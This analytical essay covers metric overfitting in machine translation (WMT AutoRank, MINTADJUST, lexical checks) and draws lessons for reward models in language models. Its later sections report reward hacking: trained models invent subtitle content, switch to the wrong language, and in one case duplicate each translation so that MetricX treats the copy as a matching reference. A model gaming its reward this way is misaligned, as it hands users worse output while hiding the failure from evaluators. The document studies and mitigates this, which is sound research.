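The WMT competition provides a public test of automatic evaluation, because the organisers have ranked systems with metrics before people rated them. In 2024 they received more systems than they could afford to have people rate, so they used a ranking method called AutoRank to decide which ones people would rate (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

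AutoRank combined a reference-based version of MetricX with the larger version of CometKiwi. For each language pair, the organisers rescaled each metric's scores so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems, then averaged the two metrics' scores. They chose metrics with different pretrained models to limit shared bias.

Unbabel's Tower system came first in all 11 language pairs. Professional translators and other trained raters then evaluated the selected systems, using ESA for nine pairs and MQM for the other two, marked with asterisks below. For these MQM scores, closer to zero is better. The table leaves out human translations:

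| Language pair | Tower's human score | Highest human score of any other system | Tower's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.2 | 93.0 | 3rd of 11 |
| English–Czech | 91.6 | 91.2 | 1st of 15 |
| English–German* | −1.9 | −1.6 | tied for 3rd of 17 |
| English–Spanish | 88.9 | 93.4 | 5th of 13 |
| English–Hindi | 90.5 | 91.3 | 2nd of 10 |
| English–Icelandic | 80.2 | 84.3 | 3rd of 10 |
| English–Japanese | 89.7 | 91.1 | tied for 6th of 12 |
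| English–Russian | 88.1 | 89.1 | 3rd of 13 |
| English–Ukrainian | 89.8 | 90.5 | 2nd of 10 |
| English–Chinese | 89.6 | 89.6 | tied for 1st of 12 |
| Japanese–Chinese* | −1.9 | −1.4 | 4th of 14 |

AutoRank overrated Tower, though Tower was clearly a strong system. In eight language pairs it was in the top group, whose systems the ratings couldn't cleanly separate. But it had the highest average outright only for English–Czech, and for English–Spanish it finished 4.5 points behind the best system.

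Kocmi and colleagues say in their summary that this was likely because they had used COMET, the same metric Tower used for MBR decoding. But they describe AutoRank as using MetricX and CometKiwi instead. Their result is therefore more worrying than the summary suggests, because Tower still ranked first everywhere on a combination of two different metrics, one of them from another developer.

Part of the mismatch may come from how the scores were averaged rather than from MBR decoding. The organisers averaged the ESA scores so that each type of text counted equally, while the MetricX scores were averages over all segments. Social media posts made up more than half of the English segments, so they counted for more in the automatic ranking than in the human one. If Tower was especially good at social media posts, AutoRank would have favoured it even without interference.

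A competition also can't separate the effect of selection from other differences between systems. Teams use different models and training data, and some also use metrics to filter that data. To measure the effect of MBR decoding, the same people would have to rate both Tower's greedy translations and the ones selected with COMET. Pombal and colleagues used the greedy translations in the work described below, but the 2024 human rankings include only one version of Tower.

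### WMT 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the organisers expected the problem, so *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) contains the warning about reranking mentioned earlier.

They also broadened AutoRank. For most language pairs, it now averaged scores from three trained metrics (CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX) and two language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A) prompted to judge translations without a reference. They hoped the language models would offset the bias toward reranked output, but acknowledged that some teams had trained their systems using the same kind of judge.

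The organisers subtracted the median from each metric's scores and divided by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile. They then averaged the metrics with equal weights. This keeps a few very bad systems from distorting the scale, but it doesn't prevent several related metrics from outvoting the rest. Some results for English to Egyptian Arabic show how that can happen. MetricX scores have a minus sign here, so closer to zero is better:

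| System | AutoRank | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Yolu | 5.4 | 0.658 | 0.323 | −6.6 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 |

Yolu ranked just above Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both judges scored its translations much lower. The three trained metrics all scored Yolu higher, and together they had more weight than the two judges. The judges weren't neutral either, since GPT-4.1's own translations were among those it rated. These scores don't show whether the metrics or the judges were more accurate, or whether reranking caused the disagreement.

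*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the official evaluation, which covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Professional annotators rated translations for half of the pairs. The analysis of tuned systems by Lavie and colleagues, described earlier, gives some support to the warning about bias, but it doesn't separate reranking from other kinds of tuning.

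For 2026 the organisers stopped using metrics to decide which systems people would rate. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced in March that people would evaluate every system, though the competition's rules allow an exception for obviously broken ones. WMT (2026) also decided against releasing a preliminary automatic ranking. Under the earlier method, a good system that a metric underrated might never have reached the human raters, and no one would have discovered the mistake.

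The conference takes place in November 2026. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes the annotation tool for the evaluation, lists the paper with the human results as still to appear. Metric developers have already scored the 2026 translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that translations humans produced by editing machine output had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while those humans wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The edited translations may be better, or the metric may favor text that began as machine output. The paper leaves that question to the official human evaluation.

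### Correcting the COMET score

If no single metric is independent, several might still be useful together. Pombal and colleagues propose a method called MINTADJUST, which estimates what COMET would normally score a translation if COMET hadn't helped choose it. It needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that didn't use metrics to choose their output.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
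3. Train a model to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
4. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Suppose ordinary translations with an XCOMET score of 0.90 and a MetricX penalty of 2 usually score about 0.84 on COMET. If a translation chosen with COMET has the same XCOMET and MetricX scores but a COMET score of 0.88, MINTADJUST would lower the 0.88 to about 0.84. The correction fails to the extent that selection has also inflated XCOMET and MetricX. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this but hope that combining several metrics will dilute their individual biases.

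They tested the method on the WMT 2024 results for Tower. Their main version used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores. They trained a separate forest for each language pair on Tower's greedy translations.

They used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric ranked Tower against the other systems. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 or 1 indicates a clear winner, and 0.5 indicates no difference. The same test is run on the metric's scores, and the metric's accuracy for that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human ratings show no difference but the metric's scores show a clear winner, the accuracy is about 0.5.

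These are the averages over the 11 language pairs. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Metric | Tower against all systems | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET-22, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

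MINTADJUST had the highest accuracy, but its lead over plain COMET was only 0.0001 against all systems and 0.0071 against the strong ones. It beat COMET in seven of the 11 language pairs, tied in two and lost in two. The largest loss was for English–Ukrainian, where its accuracy was 0.7154 and COMET's was 0.8138. The raters evaluated only ten systems for that pair, so one reversed verdict would cause a difference of about that size.

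More surprisingly, uncorrected COMET, which had been used to choose Tower's translations, did better than the metrics that hadn't. COMET's advantage against the strong systems comes almost entirely from Czech–Ukrainian, so it may be a fluke. Even so, the other neural metrics were no better. Against the strong systems, CometKiwi and XCOMET had the same accuracy to four decimal places in every language pair, and for eight pairs COMET and MetricX matched them too. This is probably because all four showed Tower as a near-certain winner. A developer who consulted all four might have mistaken their agreement for strong evidence.

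Pombal and colleagues also tried predicting COMET from other sets of metrics. The table shows the accuracy against all systems when they trained MINTADJUST on Tower's greedy translations. The right-hand column shows what they got by simply rescaling the same metrics and averaging them for each segment:

| Metrics used | MINTADJUST | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| The four in the main version | 0.8278 | 0.8190 |
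| All eight available | 0.8356 | 0.8334 |
| QE metrics only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| Reference-based metrics only | 0.8512 | 0.8457 |
| Neural metrics only | 0.8225 | 0.8199 |
| Lexical metrics only | 0.6074 | 0.5605 |

Reference-based metrics worked best, and training on translations from all the other systems raised their accuracy further, to 0.8656. The choice of metrics seems to matter more than the learned correction. Switching from the main set to reference-based metrics raised accuracy by 0.023, while MINTADJUST beat a simple average of the same metrics by less than 0.006. But the researchers compared all these versions on the same test set, so the best result may be partly due to luck. They also tested the method on only one system that used MBR decoding.

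Competition organisers could reserve some metrics for evaluation and let teams use only the others during development. Pombal and colleagues suggest this, but they note that teams could still overfit to the reserved metrics through errors that both sets of metrics share.

### Are lexical metrics a fair check?

A fall in BLEU or chrF can be a sign of overfitting to COMET, but it can also come from the way reranking selects translations. Lexical metrics share no training data with COMET, so they aren't affected by errors in its human ratings. However, neural metrics often choose wording that matches a reference less closely, which lowers lexical scores whether or not the translation is worse. In a footnote, Pombal and colleagues raise the possibility that lexical metrics are biased against translations chosen by neural metrics, and leave it to future work to measure how much of the disagreement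 is real.

Their results for Tower suggest the bias could be large. chrF had by far the lowest accuracy on average, but it beat every individual neural metric for Czech–Ukrainian, English–Icelandic, English–Japanese and Japanese–Chinese. In all four language pairs, people rated at least two other systems above Tower. Against the strong systems, chrF had its lowest accuracies for English–Czech (0.02) and English–Russian (0.04), where people rated Tower at or close to the top.

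This is roughly what we'd expect if chrF nearly always favored the strong systems and the neural metrics nearly always favored Tower. If one metric gives a p-value of 0 and another gives 1, their accuracies for that pair of systems must add up to 1, regardless of the human ratings. In nine of the 11 language pairs, the accuracies of chrF and XCOMET against the strong systems add up to between 1.00 and 1.10. Neither metric seems to have distinguished the cases where Tower was better from those where it was worse, so which metric was right depended on which system the human raters preferred.

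The size of a drop in chrF is also hard to interpret. Choosing translations with COMET lowered chrF by 3.5 points for English–Chinese but by only 1.3 for English–German, although the COMET score rose more for English–German. Chinese words often have one or two characters, so replacing a word with a synonym may leave no characters that match the reference. In the human evaluations described earlier, lexical scores dropped sharply both when people preferred the new translations, as in Google's first BLEURT study, and when they didn't, as with MetricX in the Gemini study.

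Lexical metrics are more useful for catching gross failures. When a model outputs the same hotel review for unrelated sentences, or a reranker picks Chinese text for an Icelandic translation, the output has almost no overlap with the reference. A moderate drop in a lexical score is only a reason to have people compare some of the translations.

The fairness of the check also depends on how the reference was produced. WMT (2026) says that any references for 2026 will be machine translations, either edited by people or selected and reviewed by an automatic process. A lexical metric will then tend to give higher scores to systems whose wording resembles the machine translation behind the reference. A correct but unusual translation chosen by a neural metric could lose points just because its phrasing differs from another machine's.

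## What does the case show about reward models for language models?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people would like a response to a prompt. Developers of general-purpose language models use it to choose among responses or to train the model that writes them. A QE metric plays the same role in translation, with the source sentence as the prompt and the translation as the response. QE reranking is therefore a case of best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

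The training data usually differ a little. Most QE metrics learn from numerical ratings of single translations, while most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two responses. The model gives each response a reward r, and training adjusts the rewards so that

P(i beats j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))]

matches the raters' choices as closely as possible.

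The results for QE reranking are more relevant to reward models than those for MBR decoding, which isn't best-of-n sampling in this sense because it also favors candidates that agree with the others.

### Best-of-n sampling

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as n grows. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they used a smaller model to choose responses and the gold model to score them.

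They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the chosen responses have moved from the language model's ordinary output. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of responses with a lower reward than a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen responses, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

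The table gives the KL divergence, its square root d, and the average maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, which was the metric gain in the earlier model of pool size:

| n | KL | d | Metric gain in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |

The last column is about 1.3 times d in every row. In the normal model, the metric gain and the real gain therefore both rise almost in a straight line with d. Gao and colleagues found that the gold model's score curved downwards instead:

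R = d(α − βd)

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at about 150 responses, and two-thirds of the maximum gain would remain at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

They attribute the fall, which the normal model can't explain, mainly to the reward model's scores being less reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also improved the results.

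Later work has found that the curve doesn't always have this shape. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possibilities: as selection gets stronger, quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result by at least about 0.17·ε·√N, where ε measures the reward model's error. The proof uses a response with a probability of at least 3/N, which appears in about 95% of pools of N. This response works much like the rare, overrated translation in the earlier example.

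Problems with a known answer make it possible to measure quality without people or a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model with 3 billion parameters produce up to 512 answers per problem, and counted how often the chosen answer was correct. The tests were GSM8K (school-level maths), MATH-500 (harder maths) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The table shows the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers:

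| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus a penalty for unusual answers | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| The penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty comes from a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so its reward is less reliable. Yu and colleagues trained this network only on GSM8K problems.

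When answers were chosen by reward alone, accuracy fell on all three tests as the pool of candidates grew. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward. MBR decoding gets similar protection from agreement among candidates. However, the experiments used one language model and mainly one reward model, and accuracy on two of the tests was very low to begin with.

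### Metrics as training rewards

Some developers also train translation models on metric scores, much as others train chatbots on a reward model. The earliest of the three studies below used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, applied it to ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. They had three translations of each source sentence, from ALMA, GPT-4 and a human. They scored these with a version of XCOMET that needs no reference translation, and used the highest-scoring one as the chosen translation and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected translation.

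These are the results for translation out of English. "Fine-tuning" means training on the chosen translations alone:

| Training | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| Preference optimisation | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| The same, without human translations | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| The same, with only ALMA's own translations | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

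Preference optimisation raised XCOMET, the metric used to rank the translations, by 0.84 points and CometKiwi by 2.43, but it lowered chrF. A developer who had held back CometKiwi as an independent check would have found its gain very encouraging. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that the two neural metrics rise together because their training data is similar.

It isn't clear that ALMA had learned to exploit XCOMET. The drop in chrF disappeared when the researchers removed the human translations from the pairs, and almost disappeared when both translations in each pair were ALMA's own samples. They also tried ranking by chrF, which always put the human translation first because it was the reference. ALMA's chrF score then fell to 42.50, so the training method can lower even the metric it is meant to improve. No one rated the translations, so it is unknown whether the lower chrF scores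 meant worse translations.

Outside translation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that preference optimisation can overfit without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, quality followed the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d). Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem.

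#### Invented subtitles

Reinforcement learning, like the minimum risk training described earlier, trains more directly on the reward. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it in *RIVAL* to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English.

The reward came from a 72-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose, not from an existing metric. This reward model distinguished translations by GPT-4o, treated as strong, from those by Qwen, treated as weak, with 99.5% accuracy. But when Qwen was trained on this reward, it learned to add content that wasn't in the source, and the reward model scored those translations highly.

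The reward kept rising, so the researchers noticed the problem only when they compared it with ratings from GPT-4o. By those ratings, Qwen's translations got closer to the strong ones at first and then fell behind again. They attribute this to the reward model having learned only from Qwen's original translations, while the new ones became less and less like them.

Their remedy was to keep retraining the reward model on Qwen's latest translations, alternating with further training of Qwen itself. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 4:

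| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| After round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| After round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| After round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Round 1 is in effect ordinary training with a fixed reward model, and it did worse than simple fine-tuning. Retraining the reward model helped in round 2. In round 3 the GPT-4o rating fell again, but the CometKiwi score rose slightly and so didn't show the decline.

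GPT-4o isn't an impartial judge, because it wrote the translations that Qwen was learning to match and saw them as references when judging. It rated its own translations 4.00 out of 4. Li and colleagues also had three volunteers rate translations, and the volunteers' average scores were close to GPT-4o's. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't replace having professional raters mark errors.

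On news translation, the researchers gave the reward model a second output that predicted the BLEU score. Without it, English–Chinese BLEU fell from 33.34 after the first round of training to 30.14 after the third, while CometKiwi rose from 69.64 to 71.91. With it, BLEU rose from 34.76 to 39.39 and CometKiwi from 69.12 to 72.60. The higher BLEU scores are unsurprising, but the training didn't use CometKiwi in either case, so the second output doesn't seem to have made the translations less accurate in meaning.

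#### The wrong language

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used an existing metric, MetricX-24 without a reference, as the reward. The aim was to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from, so a reward that needs only the source text was attractive. The main experiments used LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter language model that supports about 100 languages.

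After training on MetricX alone, LLaMAX translated into the wrong language 92.43% of the time, up from 7.67% before training. The researchers also saw models paraphrase the source instead of translating it, omit content, and add content. In one example, a Chinese translation about safety in gymnastics included an invented clause about athletes not having to worry. MetricX scored it at −2.05 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

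A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exploited a stranger weakness in MetricX. The metric can work with or without a reference, and it takes all the texts as one joined input. By the end of training, the model had learned to write every translation twice, so that the second copy took the place of a reference and matched the first perfectly. Trial and error was enough to find this exploit, and nothing suggests that such a small model understood how MetricX works.

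The researchers detected these failures with simple tools. A language identifier caught output in the wrong language, and token counts revealed translations that were too short or too long. They then built similar checks into the reward:

reward = −25 if the language is wrong

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment score otherwise

The word alignment score is an F1 score. A separate multilingual model matches source words with words of similar meaning in the translation. Omissions leave words unmatched in the source, and additions leave words unmatched in the translation.

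The table shows the effect of each part. spBLEU is a version of BLEU suited to many languages, and the XCOMET figures count any translation in the wrong language as the worst possible. The last two columns cover translation out of the test languages:

| Reward used to train LLaMAX | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
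| MetricX, language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check, word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check fixed the most obvious failure, but the translations were still much longer than the human references, which averaged 62.0 tokens. Adding word alignment brought them close to that length and raised spBLEU by nearly six points, yet XCOMET fell slightly. If the researchers had relied on XCOMET, they would have kept the version without word alignment, which added too much text.

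Human raters compared the final trained model with the original LLaMAX. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the original's in 24%, and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. These ratings show that the repaired reward improved translation for those two pairs. The raters didn't judge versions trained with only part of the reward, so the evidence for each repair comes from automatic measures.

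### Is training riskier than selection?

Best-of-n can raise the probability of any given output by a factor of at most n, because each of the n samples is no more likely than before to be that output. If a model produces a particular hotel review for one news sentence in a billion, choosing the best of 1,024 samples raises that to about one in a million, however highly the metric scores the review. Training has no such limit, which is how a model trained on BLEURT could end up outputting the same review over and over.

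The limit offers little protection against a failure that is already fairly common. If every sample had a 7.67% chance of being in the wrong language, 92% of pools of 32 would contain at least one such sample. A metric that always scored wrong-language samples highest could do about as much damage by selection as Liu and colleagues saw after training. The wrong-language outputs were probably concentrated in certain language pairs, but a developer who knows that a model sometimes makes a mistake shouldn't assume that selection will keep it rare.

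Liu and colleagues also compared the two approaches, using the full repaired reward for both. In one, LLaMAX generated 32 translations of each sentence, and they fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. In the other, they used reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the selected translations raised spBLEU by 1.55 points and lowered the MetricX penalty by 0.72. Reinforcement learning raised spBLEU by 2.22 and lowered the MetricX penalty by 2.02. Its gain was 1.4 times as large on spBLEU, a lexical metric, but 2.8 times as large on MetricX, which was part of the reward. Some of that extra MetricX gain may be overfitting, although XCOMET showed a similar ratio and lexical metrics often miss real improvements.

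For the same rise in reward, training with reinforcement learning isn't necessarily worse than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold model's score against the reward and found that the two methods looked similar, with reinforcement learning reaching a higher peak. The danger is that training can keep raising the reward long after the gold score has peaked, until the model gives responses that the original model would almost never have produced.

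One common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the best achievable quality, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues used a small penalty, but it didn't prevent the collapse into the wrong language.

### Which lessons carry over?

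The best-supported lesson is that **accuracy on ordinary outputs isn't enough**. COMET-QE agreed reasonably well with people on ordinary translations but chose worse ones than beam search. The reward model in *RIVAL* was right 99.5% of the time and still rewarded invented subtitles. The falling accuracy on maths and reasoning problems, measured by correct answers, shows the same thing for general reward models. Ordinary accuracy is still useful to developers, because Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up about equally well under selection. But developers can't tell from it how much selection is safe.

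**A second model of the same kind isn't an independent check.** In translation, there is strong evidence that related metrics rise together. Training on translations chosen by XCOMET raised CometKiwi scores even more than XCOMET scores, and metrics that Unbabel hadn't used to choose its translations still ranked its system first everywhere at WMT 2024. Two reward models trained on similar human preferences would probably share errors too, but the experiments described here don't test this. Gao and colleagues treated their gold model as the truth, so it couldn't be wrong in the same way as the smaller models. They mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real human judgments.

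**A stronger generator gains less from selection.** Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher score and gained less from selection, but the gap between reward and gold score was almost the same, and quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. If the benefit keeps shrinking as models get stronger while the overfitting stays constant, selection will eventually stop being worthwhile. That fits the disappointing results for single metrics in the Gemini study. The evidence is thin, though, because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and the Gemini study only one translator. The trend could also reverse, because a stronger model's responses may look more like the good examples that the reward model learned from.

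**Combining reward models with different flaws is safer than relying on one.** In translation, professional raters scored the output chosen by combinations of metrics above that of greedy search, but not the output chosen by single metrics. The predicted BLEU score in *RIVAL* and the word alignment score in *Mending the Holes* suggest that combining also helps in training. Researchers who extended Gao and colleagues' setup found that using several reward models conservatively reduced overfitting, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. This supports the lesson for general reward models, but the study again used a model in place of people, and it doesn't show that combining similar reward models helps as much as combining very different ones.

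**The selected outputs need an independent check.** Only human ratings revealed that COMET-QE's choices for English–Russian were worse than ordinary output. For maths problems, an answer key can replace raters and is cheaper and more reliable. Advice and essays have no answer key, so the case for using human ratings there rests on the translation results and the lack of a good alternative. None of the experiments on general reward models described here had people judge the chosen responses, so they can't show how often people would have disagreed with the automatic judge.

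Human ratings can be misleading too. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Crowd workers' rankings of translations also proved unreliable. A reward model trained on hasty judgments may learn what looks good at a glance, and more ratings of the same kind won't correct the problem.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Translation is unusually easy to evaluate. Developers can compare output with human references, professionals can mark individual errors, and WMT tests the metrics every year.

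Reward models for open-ended answers mostly lack these checks. Two good answers to a request for advice may have almost nothing in common, so low overlap with a reference answer is little evidence that an answer is bad. Raters usually say which response they prefer without marking what is wrong with the other. The same reward model may also have to judge code, stories and medical answers, each with its own kinds of mistakes. Liu and colleagues could repair their reward because its main failures, such as the wrong language or unmatched words, were simple to define. No comparable test detects a persuasive answer that is subtly wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that it is impossible to list every way to exploit a reward model, so they penalise unusual answers in general.

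All this suggests that overfitting is harder to detect in general reward models than in translation metrics. It doesn't follow that the overfitting itself is worse. Most translation metrics are fixed models that learned from the output of older systems, whereas a developer can retrain a reward model on the current model's responses. Gao and colleagues estimated what this would be worth for reinforcement learning. If the training covers a total distance d, and the developer collects new human feedback and retrains the reward model in k equal stages, the predicted quality is

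R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from retraining is therefore β·d·log k. This gain offsets some of the harm from unfamiliar responses, but not the harm from the ordinary errors that lower α. The researchers didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next. *RIVAL* partly tests it in translation, using GPT-4o's translations in place of new human feedback. For subtitles, the first retraining raised the GPT-4o rating by 0.42 and the second lowered it by 0.15.
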